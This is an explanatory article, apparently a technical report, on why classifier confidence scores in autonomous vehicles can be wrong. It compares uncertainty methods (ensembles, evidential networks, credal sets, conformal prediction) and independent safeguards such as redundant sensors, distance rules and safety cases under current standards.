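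The true class probability separates right answers from wrong ones much better than confidence does. If it is above 50%, the answer is right, because no other class can have a higher probability. With three classes, a value below 33% means the answer is wrong, because some other class must have a higher probability. Values in between can occur with either right or wrong answers.

Corbière trained an auxiliary network, ConfidNet, to estimate the true class probability (the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class) from the image, because the correct class is unknown on the road. In his tests on ordinary photographs and road scenes, ConfidNet detected the classifier's errors better than several established uncertainty methods. A small auxiliary network that reuses the classifier's features adds far less computation than an ensemble.

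ConfidNet needs examples of the classifier's errors to learn from, but a good classifier makes few on its training images. If the classifier gets 99.9% of 10,000 images right, ConfidNet has only ten errors to learn from. Engineers can reserve extra images for training ConfidNet, and Corbière lists generating artificial errors as future work. Wrong labels, however, mislead both networks. If a person pushing a bicycle is labeled "cyclist", a prediction of "cyclist, 99%" counts as correct, and ConfidNet learns to rate that prediction as reliable.

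Unfamiliar objects pose a similar problem, because the auxiliary network was not trained on examples of them either. The thesis therefore develops a measure meant to catch both ordinary errors and unfamiliar inputs. The measure is based on a different type of classifier, called an evidential network.

### Networks that output evidence

An evidential network gives each class *c* an amount of evidence *e*, which is zero or more, instead of a percentage. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, set out the usual formulas. Adding 1 to each class's evidence and summing over the classes gives a total *S*, from which follow

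probability of class *c* = (*e*ᶜ + 1) / *S*  and  uncertainty = number of classes / *S*.

For three classes, this can distinguish an ambiguous image from one about which the network has no evidence:

| Evidence for vehicle, cyclist, pedestrian | Highest probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 297, 0, 0 | 99.3% | 1% |
| 99, 99, 99 | 33.3% | 1% |
| 0, 0, 0 | 33.3% | 100% |

The middle row might describe a blurred figure of a kind common in the training data, and the bottom row an object missing from it. Softmax would give every class 33.3% in both cases. An evidential network also needs only one pass per image, which took 6 milliseconds in Manchingal and colleagues' test.

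The formulas work only if the network outputs little evidence for unfamiliar images, and critics argue that nothing in training makes it do so. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show that the loss functions proposed for such networks don't favour accurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose the network divides its belief between two hypotheses, that such images show a cyclist 60% of the time or 90% of the time. With a common type of loss, its loss is a weighted average of the losses for the two hypotheses. Unless those are equal, the network can lower its loss by putting all its belief in the better hypothesis. Training therefore favors certainty about the exact probability, even if the network has seen only a few examples. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning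 a Mirage?* (2024) reviews a theorem showing that, without an extra penalty, the best solution concentrates all belief on a single point.

Engineers add such a penalty to keep some uncertainty, but how much remains depends partly on the penalty's strength. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting measures as relative rather than absolute. An image with 20% uncertainty may be less familiar than one with 10%, but the percentages have no fixed meaning that would allow them to be compared with a braking threshold.

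Evidential networks can still be useful in practice. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of search-engine clicks, accepts the theoretical criticism of them but uses them as a heuristic. It uses a penalty and stops training early to keep the network's predicted distribution from collapsing to a point.

### Ranges of probability

Manchingal and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental because no single probability distribution can express ignorance. In their example, someone draws a card from an unknown deck that may have missing or duplicate cards. Giving the ace of spades a probability of 1 in 52 assumes that the deck is standard and complete. Similarly, a classifier's output of "pedestrian 50%, cyclist 50%" could come from thousands of evenly split examples or from no relevant examples.

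They propose replacing the single distribution with a credal set, a set of distributions that all count as possible. One way to produce such a set is a random-set network, which can assign weight to groups of classes. Suppose it gives 60% to "vehicle", 30% to "cyclist or pedestrian" without choosing between them, and 10% to "any of the three". The lower limit for each class includes only the weight that must belong to it, and the upper limit includes all the weight that could:

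| Class | Lower limit | Upper limit | Single probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 60% | 70% | 63.3% |
| Cyclist | 0% | 40% | 18.3% |
| Pedestrian | 0% | 40% | 18.3% |

The last column shows each group's weight divided equally among its members. A planner that accepts only one number per class would receive this column, which doesn't show that the chance of a pedestrian might be anywhere from zero to 40%.

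Ten classes can form 1,013 groups of two or more, which is too many for a practical network, so the random-set network uses only a small selection. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) reports an experiment with 20 groups on CIFAR-10. With such a selection, the random-set network was as fast as an ordinary one, at 1.9 milliseconds per image, while an ensemble that outputs credal sets took 63 milliseconds.

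A range can also run from the lowest to the highest probability that an ensemble's members give a class. For the three networks that disagreed earlier, it would be 10–99% for "vehicle" and 0.5–60% for "pedestrian". For the three that shared a gap in their data, it would be 98.8–99.5% for "cyclist", which is narrow but wrong. A credal set can be as overconfident as a single score if everything used to build it comes from the same misleading data.

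#### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that one probability distribution is enough to distinguish ignorance from known randomness if it covers the possible values of the probability itself. Suppose one classifier has no relevant examples and treats every chance of "pedestrian" from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Another has 998 examples, half of them pedestrians. Both give "pedestrian" 50%. If each then gets ten new examples, all pedestrians, Bayes' rule moves the first to 92% and the second to only 50.5%. Their distributions differed before the new examples, though the 50% figure did not show it.

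Manchingal and colleagues concede that Bayesian models with several levels can represent epistemic uncertainty, and they don't want to abandon Bayesian methods. They object that such models take too much computation and that someone has to choose a prior even without evidence to base it on. Treating all values of a probability *p* as equally likely is already an assumption, and it has the odd consequence that the values of *p*² are not equally likely. Manchingal and colleagues mistakenly apply this criticism to Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians use because it doesn't depend on such a change of scale.

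The critics of evidential networks also come close to the Bayesian view. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concludes that learning epistemic uncertainty appears to be "necessarily Bayesian and requires a prior". If so, a prior is unavoidable, and supporters of credal sets can respond only by using many priors and reporting the range of results.

How much a range of probabilities helps a car depends largely on how the planner uses it. Suppose the chance of an obstacle is between 0% and 2%, and the car should brake above 0.1%. The car should drive on at the lower limit and brake at the upper one, so the range alone doesn't determine what it should do. A planner that always uses the upper limit would catch some errors that it would miss with a single low score, but it would also stop whenever the range is wide, which could be very often. Using the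 average would reduce the range to a single probability again.

#### The experiments

Manchingal and colleagues trained a standard ResNet50 and a random-set version of it on ImageNet, then tested both on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs selected because they mislead image classifiers. The standard network remained highly confident when it was wrong, while the random-set network was less confident in its wrong answers. A classifier in a car should also be less confident when it is wrong, but the selection of the images probably put the standard network at a disadvantage. The random-set network must also stay confident in its right answers to be useful.

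On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared several networks that output sets of probabilities with Bayesian and ensemble methods. The set-output networks generally separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones more reliably, were more accurate, and had a lower expected calibration error. In a related test, the random-set network's output had low entropy on CIFAR-10 images and high entropy on photographs of house numbers.

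The developers of these methods produced these results themselves, using small images of single objects. They acknowledge that there is no accepted overall measure for comparing a set of probabilities with a single probability, and that most of their methods give no statistical guarantee. They describe how the approach could extend to object detection, but only as a future possibility. The thesis applies random-set networks to classifying the weather for autonomous racing cars, which is closer to driving but involves far fewer surprises than a city street.

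Studies by other researchers conflict on one of the underlying assumptions, that a larger credal set indicates more epistemic uncertainty. According to Manchingal and colleagues, one study found that set size was a good measure with two classes but a poorer one with more. A later study found that it remained reliable with many classes, including on ImageNet. This conflict is relevant to driving because a car's classifier has many classes.

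### Comparisons on driving data

On driving data, ensembles have the best record of giving wrong answers low confidence. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) tested several methods on MUAD, a dataset of street scenes made for research on uncertainty in driving, using the same basic network throughout. An ensemble of four networks scored best on most measures, including those for setting aside doubtful answers and recognising unfamiliar inputs, but it was less well calibrated than the single network. Temperature scaling might correct the calibration afterwards, but it can't give a model the ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

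*Invascal* (2026) made a similar comparison for networks that assign each lidar point to a class. Temperature scaling improved the calibration of the ordinary network. Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes was much slower and had mixed results. The paper's own method, which needs no repeated passes, performed best, though its developers chose and ran the comparison.

Landgraf and colleagues tested four methods on Cityscapes with a network based on SAM2, a large pretrained image model. One was an ensemble in which, to save time, a single encoder extracted features from the image and ten decoders each turned those features into classes. The other three were Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes, an evidential network, and averaging over flipped and rescaled copies of each image.

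The ensemble had the best calibration and uncertainty estimates on ordinary Cityscapes images, but it was slightly less accurate and much slower. The evidential network was the worst on every measure, which is consistent with the theoretical criticism. The unmodified network was the fastest and was well calibrated, but its uncertainty estimates were the second worst at identifying errors. Good calibration on familiar images is therefore a poor indicator of how well a network's uncertainty estimates identify its errors. The shared encoder may also limit the ensemble, because none of the ten decoders can use detail that the encoder fails to extract.

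Landgraf and colleagues measure the share of wrong pixels whose uncertainty is above a threshold, which they set at each image's median uncertainty. Half the pixels in every image therefore count as uncertain, and a method that picked them at random would catch half the errors. If 5% of pixels are wrong and a good method flags 95% of those, only 0.25% of all pixels are unflagged errors, but the car would have to treat half of each image as unreliable. At a threshold that a car could use, such as 99% confidence, more errors would go unflagged, and the methods could rank differently.

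## How can a vehicle stay safe when the confidence score is wrong?

No known correction gives every wrong answer a low score, so a car also needs safeguards that work when the score is high and wrong. Engineers can choose from several, listed here from the most dependent on the classifier's score to the least:

| Safeguard | Use of the score | Assumption that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting low-confidence outputs | Relies on it entirely | Wrong answers get low scores |
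| Conformal prediction | Uses it, but measures its errors first | The road resembles the calibration data |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Uses other signals from the network or the image | Inputs that cause errors look unfamiliar |
| Correcting perception while driving | None, but uses perception's other outputs | Engineers know how far those outputs can be off |
| Independent sensing | None | The sensors don't fail together |
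| Rules on distance and speed | None | The measured distances, speeds and braking power are right |

### Rejecting low-confidence outputs

A classifier with a rejection option gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold, and the car then slows down, checks a map or asks for help. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as turning wrong answers into rejections, which the rest of the system can handle more easily.

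The rule accepts every wrong answer whose score is above the threshold. Raising the threshold from 99% to 99.9% would reject a wrong answer scored at 99.5%, but would still accept one scored at 99.95%. The car would also reject every right answer scored between 99% and 99.9%.

Khokhar and colleagues applied the same 80% threshold to several types of classifier that label computer network traffic as normal or as an attack. A fifth of the test data came from kinds of attack they had left out of the training data.

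| Classifier | Wrong answers without the threshold | Wrong answers accepted with it | Outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 12.3% | 12.3% | 0% |
| Random forest | 12.3% | 12.3% | 0.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 26.9% | 26.8% | 0.1% |
| Logistic regression | 24.5% | 1.7% | 62.1% |

The decision tree gives every answer a probability of 100%, so no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. A threshold removed most of logistic regression's errors, but 63% of the outputs it rejected were correct, and a car that rejected too many correct outputs could hardly drive.

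### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses the classifier's percentages, but doesn't take them at face value. It outputs a set of classes instead of a single class, and the set should contain the correct class with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Engineers collect 999 labelled calibration images from outside the training set.
2. For each image, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The result is 0.01 if the network gives the correct class 99%, and 0.98 if it gives it only 2%.
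3. They sort the 999 results and take the 990th smallest as the limit.
4. For a new image, the output includes every class for which 1 minus the probability is at or below the limit.

If the 990th smallest result is 0.995, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.5%. In the earlier example, the probabilities were 99.1% for "vehicle", 0.7% for "cyclist" and 0.2% for "pedestrian", so the output is "vehicle or cyclist" and the planner has to leave room for both.

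The 999 calibration results and the result for the new image's correct class make 1,000 results. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its result is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 places when they are sorted. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, and whenever it is, the set contains the correct class.

The guarantee holds even if the network is overconfident. An overconfident network gives some correct classes very low probabilities, which raises the limit and makes the sets larger. The sets may then be too large to be useful. For example, if every set contains "pedestrian", the car has to treat every object as a pedestrian.

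The guarantee holds on average over all images, so, like calibration, it can hide a high error rate for one group, such as people pushing bicycles. Engineers can run the procedure separately for such a group if they have enough calibration images of it.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected. With one set of 999 images, the true miss rate is typically between 0.7% and 1.3%. The strictest guarantee 999 images can support is 99.9%, which uses the largest of the 999 results as the limit. A guarantee of one miss in a million would need 999,999 images.

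If engineers calibrate on daytime images and the car drives at night, the counting argument no longer applies, and the output doesn't show this. Successive frames from one video don't count as separate calibration images. The procedure can't include a class in its set if that class is missing from the network's list, and it produces no set for an object that the detector misses.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

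An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual an input is and rejects it if the score passes a limit. One method uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. It measures this level as the natural logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. For the earlier logits 6, 1 and 0, the value is about 6.0. For 2, −3 and −4, which give the same percentages, it is about 2.0. If most training images have values near 6, the detector can flag the image with 2.0 despite its 99.1% confidence.

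Other detectors measure how far the image's features lie from those of the training images, or compare the images directly. *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) tested a direct comparison on German traffic signs. Its program, SafeML II, collects 15 images that the classifier has put in the same class and compares the distribution of their pixel values with that of the training images for the class. If the difference is slightly too large, the car collects more images. If it is much too large, the car hands the decision to the driver or a remote operator.

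Collecting 15 images at ten a second takes 1.5 seconds, during which a car travelling at 44 mph covers about 30 metres. Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be used when the driver has too little time to respond. They also assume that the training data covers most situations and has perfect labels. Comparing pixel values should work well for detecting fog or a faulty camera, but an image with ordinary colours and brightness can still mislead the classifier.

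Khokhar and colleagues combined the same decision tree that defeated the threshold with a separate program that checks each input. These are the results with the better of two such programs:

| Data | Wrong answers without the check | Wrong answers accepted with it | Inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 12.3% | 2.6% | 22.2% |
| Metro train | 12.6% | less than 0.1% | 12.6% |
| Software services | 6.3% | 2.1% | 6.6% |

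On the metro data, the check rejected almost all the wrong answers and almost no correct ones. It succeeded where the threshold failed because it doesn't use the decision tree's score. The input checks worked much less well on photographs of food, some of them rotated, recoloured or covered in noise. They rejected few images and removed few errors. A car's camera images are more like the food photographs than the metro readings.

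Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss errors on familiar ones. For example, it would not flag people pushing bicycles if annotators had labelled such people "cyclist" in the training data. A real detector can also miss an unfamiliar object whose features are nearly the same as those of a familiar one.

The National Academies add that such detectors depend on the assumption that the training data varies in all the important ways in which new inputs will differ from it, and that nobody can check this assumption before the car is in use. For example, a detector developed on images with varied weather and lighting may learn to notice changes in those conditions but not an unusual posture.

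### Correcting perception while driving

Designers can also assume that a car's perception is inaccurate and allow for the error. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 mph. If you keep the reading 5 mph below the speed limit, you won't speed, even though you don't know your exact speed.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, applied this idea to a simulated car that follows another vehicle along a lane. One neural network detects the vehicle ahead and another detects the lane. The software uses their outputs and a depth camera to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead, the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane.

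The researchers drove the simulated car for three hours in 20 kinds of weather and recorded 5,000 pairs of estimated and true values. They used these pairs to train a Bayesian neural network that takes an estimate and produces a set of true situations that could have led to it. While the car drives, the correction program picks the riskiest situation in the set, such as the one where the vehicle ahead is closest, and the controller acts as if that situation were the true one.

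The researchers proved that this keeps the car safe if three conditions hold. The controller must be safe when perception is perfect, the set must always contain the true situation, and any action that is safe in the riskiest situation must also be safe in every other situation in the set. The last condition is reasonable for following a vehicle in a lane. It is harder to meet on a busy street, where steering away from a possible pedestrian on the left may bring the car closer to a cyclist on the right.

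The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three stretches of road, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With the neural networks and no correction, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe, and the nine clear-weather scenarios stayed safe.

| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by the correction |
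|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues found that in the 12 scenarios that stayed unsafe, the set did not always contain the true situation. In a separate test on new scenarios, it contained the true situation in 91.2% of cases. Nine of the 12 failures involved the Pure Pursuit steering method, and seven happened on the left-hand curve. The weather and the perception networks were the same for every steering method, so the steering method evidently matters too.

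The correction slowed the car only slightly. In the scenarios it kept safe, the car took 1% to 5% longer than with perfect perception. In the 33 it rescued, the car took 2.8% longer on average. The researchers chose the bad weather to make perception fail, so 45 failures in 54 is not an estimate of how often perception fails on real roads.

Conformal prediction could give the set a stated probability of containing the true situation, but even 99% would be low for a decision the car makes many times a second. The method corrects distances and angles but not classes. Its main weakness is an error larger than any the engineers have recorded. Dragos Margineantu, an AI specialist at Boeing, told Quanta Magazine that most errors happen "when we do things that we think we know."

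### Different sensors and class-free detection

A separate sensor can detect an object regardless of how the camera's classifier labels it. The National Academies suggest adding radar and lidar, which can work well when recognition from camera images fails. These sensors don't need to classify an object to detect it. A lidar program can divide the space ahead into small cells and mark each one where something above the road surface reflects laser pulses. If marked cells lie in the car's path, the car brakes.

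In Tempe, the Uber car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 44 mph, so she was about 110 metres away. A car at that speed can stop in about 42 metres if it reacts in half a second and brakes hard. Because she was not yet in the car's lane, the software would have had to track her sideways movement, but it could have done so without choosing between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other".

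Class-free detection makes its own errors. Spray, steam or a plastic bag can return laser pulses and cause needless braking, while a very dark object may return too few to be detected. Lidar also doesn't help when the danger is not a solid object. The gap between two traffic cones is empty even if construction workers are on the road behind them, so a class-free detector would not have kept the Waymo cars out of closed lanes.

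Fränzle, Hagemann and colleagues (2023) prove in *Safer Than Perception* that, with a second source of information, the risk of misjudging a safety-critical condition can be far lower than the risk of a single misclassification. But a car that drives on only if two sensors both report "clear" has more false alarms. If each sensor independently gives a false alarm on 1% of clear roads, the car stops needlessly on about 2% of them.

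The proof assumes independent errors, but two channels can fail together because of fog, shared gaps in training data, a shared power supply, or a shared tracking program that discards what either of them reports. For example, the software may delete a lidar detection because the camera's classifier has labelled that part of the image "road, 99%".

Khokhar and colleagues measured how often two classifiers, a decision tree and a logistic regression model, were wrong on the same input. With an 80% threshold, they accepted wrong answers for 10.4% and 8.4% of inputs respectively, on average over the three datasets. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on slightly less than 1% of inputs, but both were wrong on about 6%. The researchers had withheld the same kinds of attack and failure from both models' training data, which probably explains much of the overlap.

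### Rules on distance and speed

A car can keep a safe distance from a vehicle ahead without knowing what kind of vehicle it is. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the driving-technology company Mobileye, gives the minimum distance as

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*B*),

where *v* is the car's speed, *w* the speed of the vehicle ahead and ρ the car's reaction time. The formula assumes the worst case: the car accelerates at *a* until it reacts and then brakes at only *b*, while the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, at *B*. Miao and colleagues' controller used the RSS formula for emergencies such as an imminent collision.

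If both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), the reaction time is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 6 and 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is 22 metres. It rises to 47 metres if the vehicle ahead is stationary. A car that mistakes a parked vehicle for one moving at 20 metres per second can therefore follow the rule and still be 25 metres too close. The rule also does not protect against hitting an object that perception fails to report.

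Another rule limits the car's speed so that it can stop within the distance its sensors have confirmed to be clear. If that distance is 30 metres, and the car reacts in half a second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed is about 36 mph. On a wet road where it can brake only half as hard, the highest safe speed is 27 mph.

This rule handles missing information better than a confidence threshold does. If fog shortens the distance that the sensors can confirm, the car slows down, even if the classifier gives a 99.9% confidence score that the road is empty. But the rule requires an accurate estimate of the sensors' current range. Lidar software that counts a lack of returned pulses as proof of a clear road will allow too high a speed when rain absorbs or scatters the pulses.

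### Slowing down and stopping

Most of these safeguards end with the car slowing down or stopping. Slowing down is usually the milder response, and it shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors more time. Khokhar and colleagues note that the right response depends on the system. A train can stop when a component repeatedly gives no output, but an aircraft has to keep flying.

An automated car that stops suddenly endangers the people behind it. Suppose a human driver follows at 20 metres per second, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the automated car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the driver needs a gap of about 38 metres to avoid a collision. If it brakes at 4, about 14 metres is enough. A car that has detected something doubtful far ahead should therefore brake gently and early, and brake hard only for an obstacle it can't otherwise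 avoid.

Where the car stops also matters. A stationary car on a motorway can cause a crash, and a robotaxi that stops at an emergency scene can block an ambulance. Leaving the lane can be dangerous too, as when the Cruise taxi tried to reach the kerb with a woman underneath it.

China's new mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the standard requires a car that relies on a human as a fallback to perform a "minimum risk maneuver" if that person fails to take over, and the car must be able to change lanes during the maneuver.

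### What standards and regulators require

ISO 21448 is the car industry's standard for hazards that arise even when no part has broken. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Manufacturers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI component and its data, the argument that the component meets them, and monitoring after release. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case (a documented argument that the product is safe enough) and measurements that show whether the argument's assumptions still hold in use. None of the three sets a confidence level above which a car may act.

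On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Emirati news agency WAM lists the main requirements in *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human. They must also monitor the cars after release, and each car must record safety-relevant data.

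*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft rules by the law firm Sidley, notes that they rely on a safety case instead of a single performance figure. A manufacturer must therefore itself explain why perception errors don't make the car unsafe. A proposed amendment from June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures, for example with a fallback or different kinds of redundant system, and to document the limits of their simulations.

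The UN rules for autonomous vehicles don't allow systems that modify themselves by learning in real time, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones. For unfamiliar scenes, the National Academies recommend an "outer loop", in which the system detects new kinds of input and engineers collect data on them and retrain the model. Under the UN rules, that retraining has to happen outside the car, and the manufacturer needs evidence that the new version is safe.

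The National Academies also want components that detect inputs they can't handle reliably, and methods for tracing an error to the training data or to conditions the system was not designed for. They recommend measuring performance in specific scenarios, because general measures are usually not enough to evaluate safety. These are mostly research aims, so an assessor can't yet assume that a supplier has achieved them.

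### What an assessor should ask for

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, describe how to examine a safety argument by asking separately whether its stated conditions are right, whether its evidence is valid, and whether its conclusion follows from that evidence. An argument based on calibration can fail on any of these. The tests may have taken place in dry daylight although the car also drives on wet nights. The test labels may have a higher error rate than the classifier is supposed to have. Even with perfect evidence, it does not follow that the car is safe because its classifier is calibrated.

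Burton and Herd found no consensus in the industry on which methods are sufficient to evaluate machine learning in a safety-critical setting. They also warn that attempts to calculate a single level of confidence in a whole safety argument depend on subjective judgements. An assessor will learn more from specific evidence, including:

- the number of errors above the car's threshold in each important condition, checked against labels from people who did not label the training data;
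- the car's response when engineers replace correct classes in recorded drives with wrong ones at 99%;
- the number of scenes in which both of two supposedly independent channels failed;
- how often each safeguard slows or stops the car, where it stops, and what happens behind it;
- the scores, discarded detections and planner inputs that the car records, both before crashes and in ordinary driving.

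The replacement test is useful because engineers don't have to find the scenes in which the classifier is confidently wrong. They assume that such scenes exist and check whether the rest of the car can still keep it safe.

### A short safety argument

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that, on an unlit street in the rain, its car won't hit a person who is on the road at least 30 metres ahead. The speed limit and sample sizes in this example are calculated, and the other figures are invented.

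| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 mph, the car can stop within 30 metres | Braking tests on wet roads | It reacts within half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared or more |
| Lidar misses fewer than one person in 1,000 at that distance | 3,000 independent approaches without a miss | The test covers the clothing, postures and rain found on the road |
| Radar detects at least nine in ten of the people lidar misses | 29 independent lidar misses, all detected by radar | The misses produced for the test resemble those on the road |
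| Either sensor can make the car brake, and no class or score can cancel the braking | Replayed drives with wrong classes at 99% | The replay uses the same software as the car |
| The car slows down when rain shortens the range of its sensors | Tests in increasingly heavy rain | The car measures that range correctly |

Together, the lidar and radar claims put the rate of missed people below one in 10,000. Each claim has 95% statistical confidence, so the manufacturer can be at least 90% confident that both are true. The calculation doesn't assume that the two sensors fail independently, because the radar test uses only cases that lidar missed. This approach also requires much less testing than trying both sensors together, which would take about 30,000 approaches without a joint miss. However, realistic lidar misses are hard to produce, since the real ones may have causes nobody has thought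 of.

The classifier can still make the car slow down earlier for a child near the kerb or give a cyclist more room. If it labels the person "vehicle, 99%" or "plastic bag, 99%", the car loses that extra caution but stops anyway.

The argument doesn't cover someone who steps out from between parked cars ten metres ahead. On the same wet road, the car could stop in that distance only if it were travelling at 14 mph or less, so the manufacturer would need a separate speed rule for streets with parked cars. The argument also doesn't cover a closed lane or a police officer's hand signals, which require the car to understand the scene as well as detect objects.

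The car will also stop for real plastic bags. A manufacturer could reduce these stops by letting "plastic bag, 99.9%" cancel the braking, but the car's safety would then depend on the score again. To justify the change, the manufacturer would have to show how often such outputs are wrong on wet, unlit streets. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent objects with that label, all of which would have to be bags.
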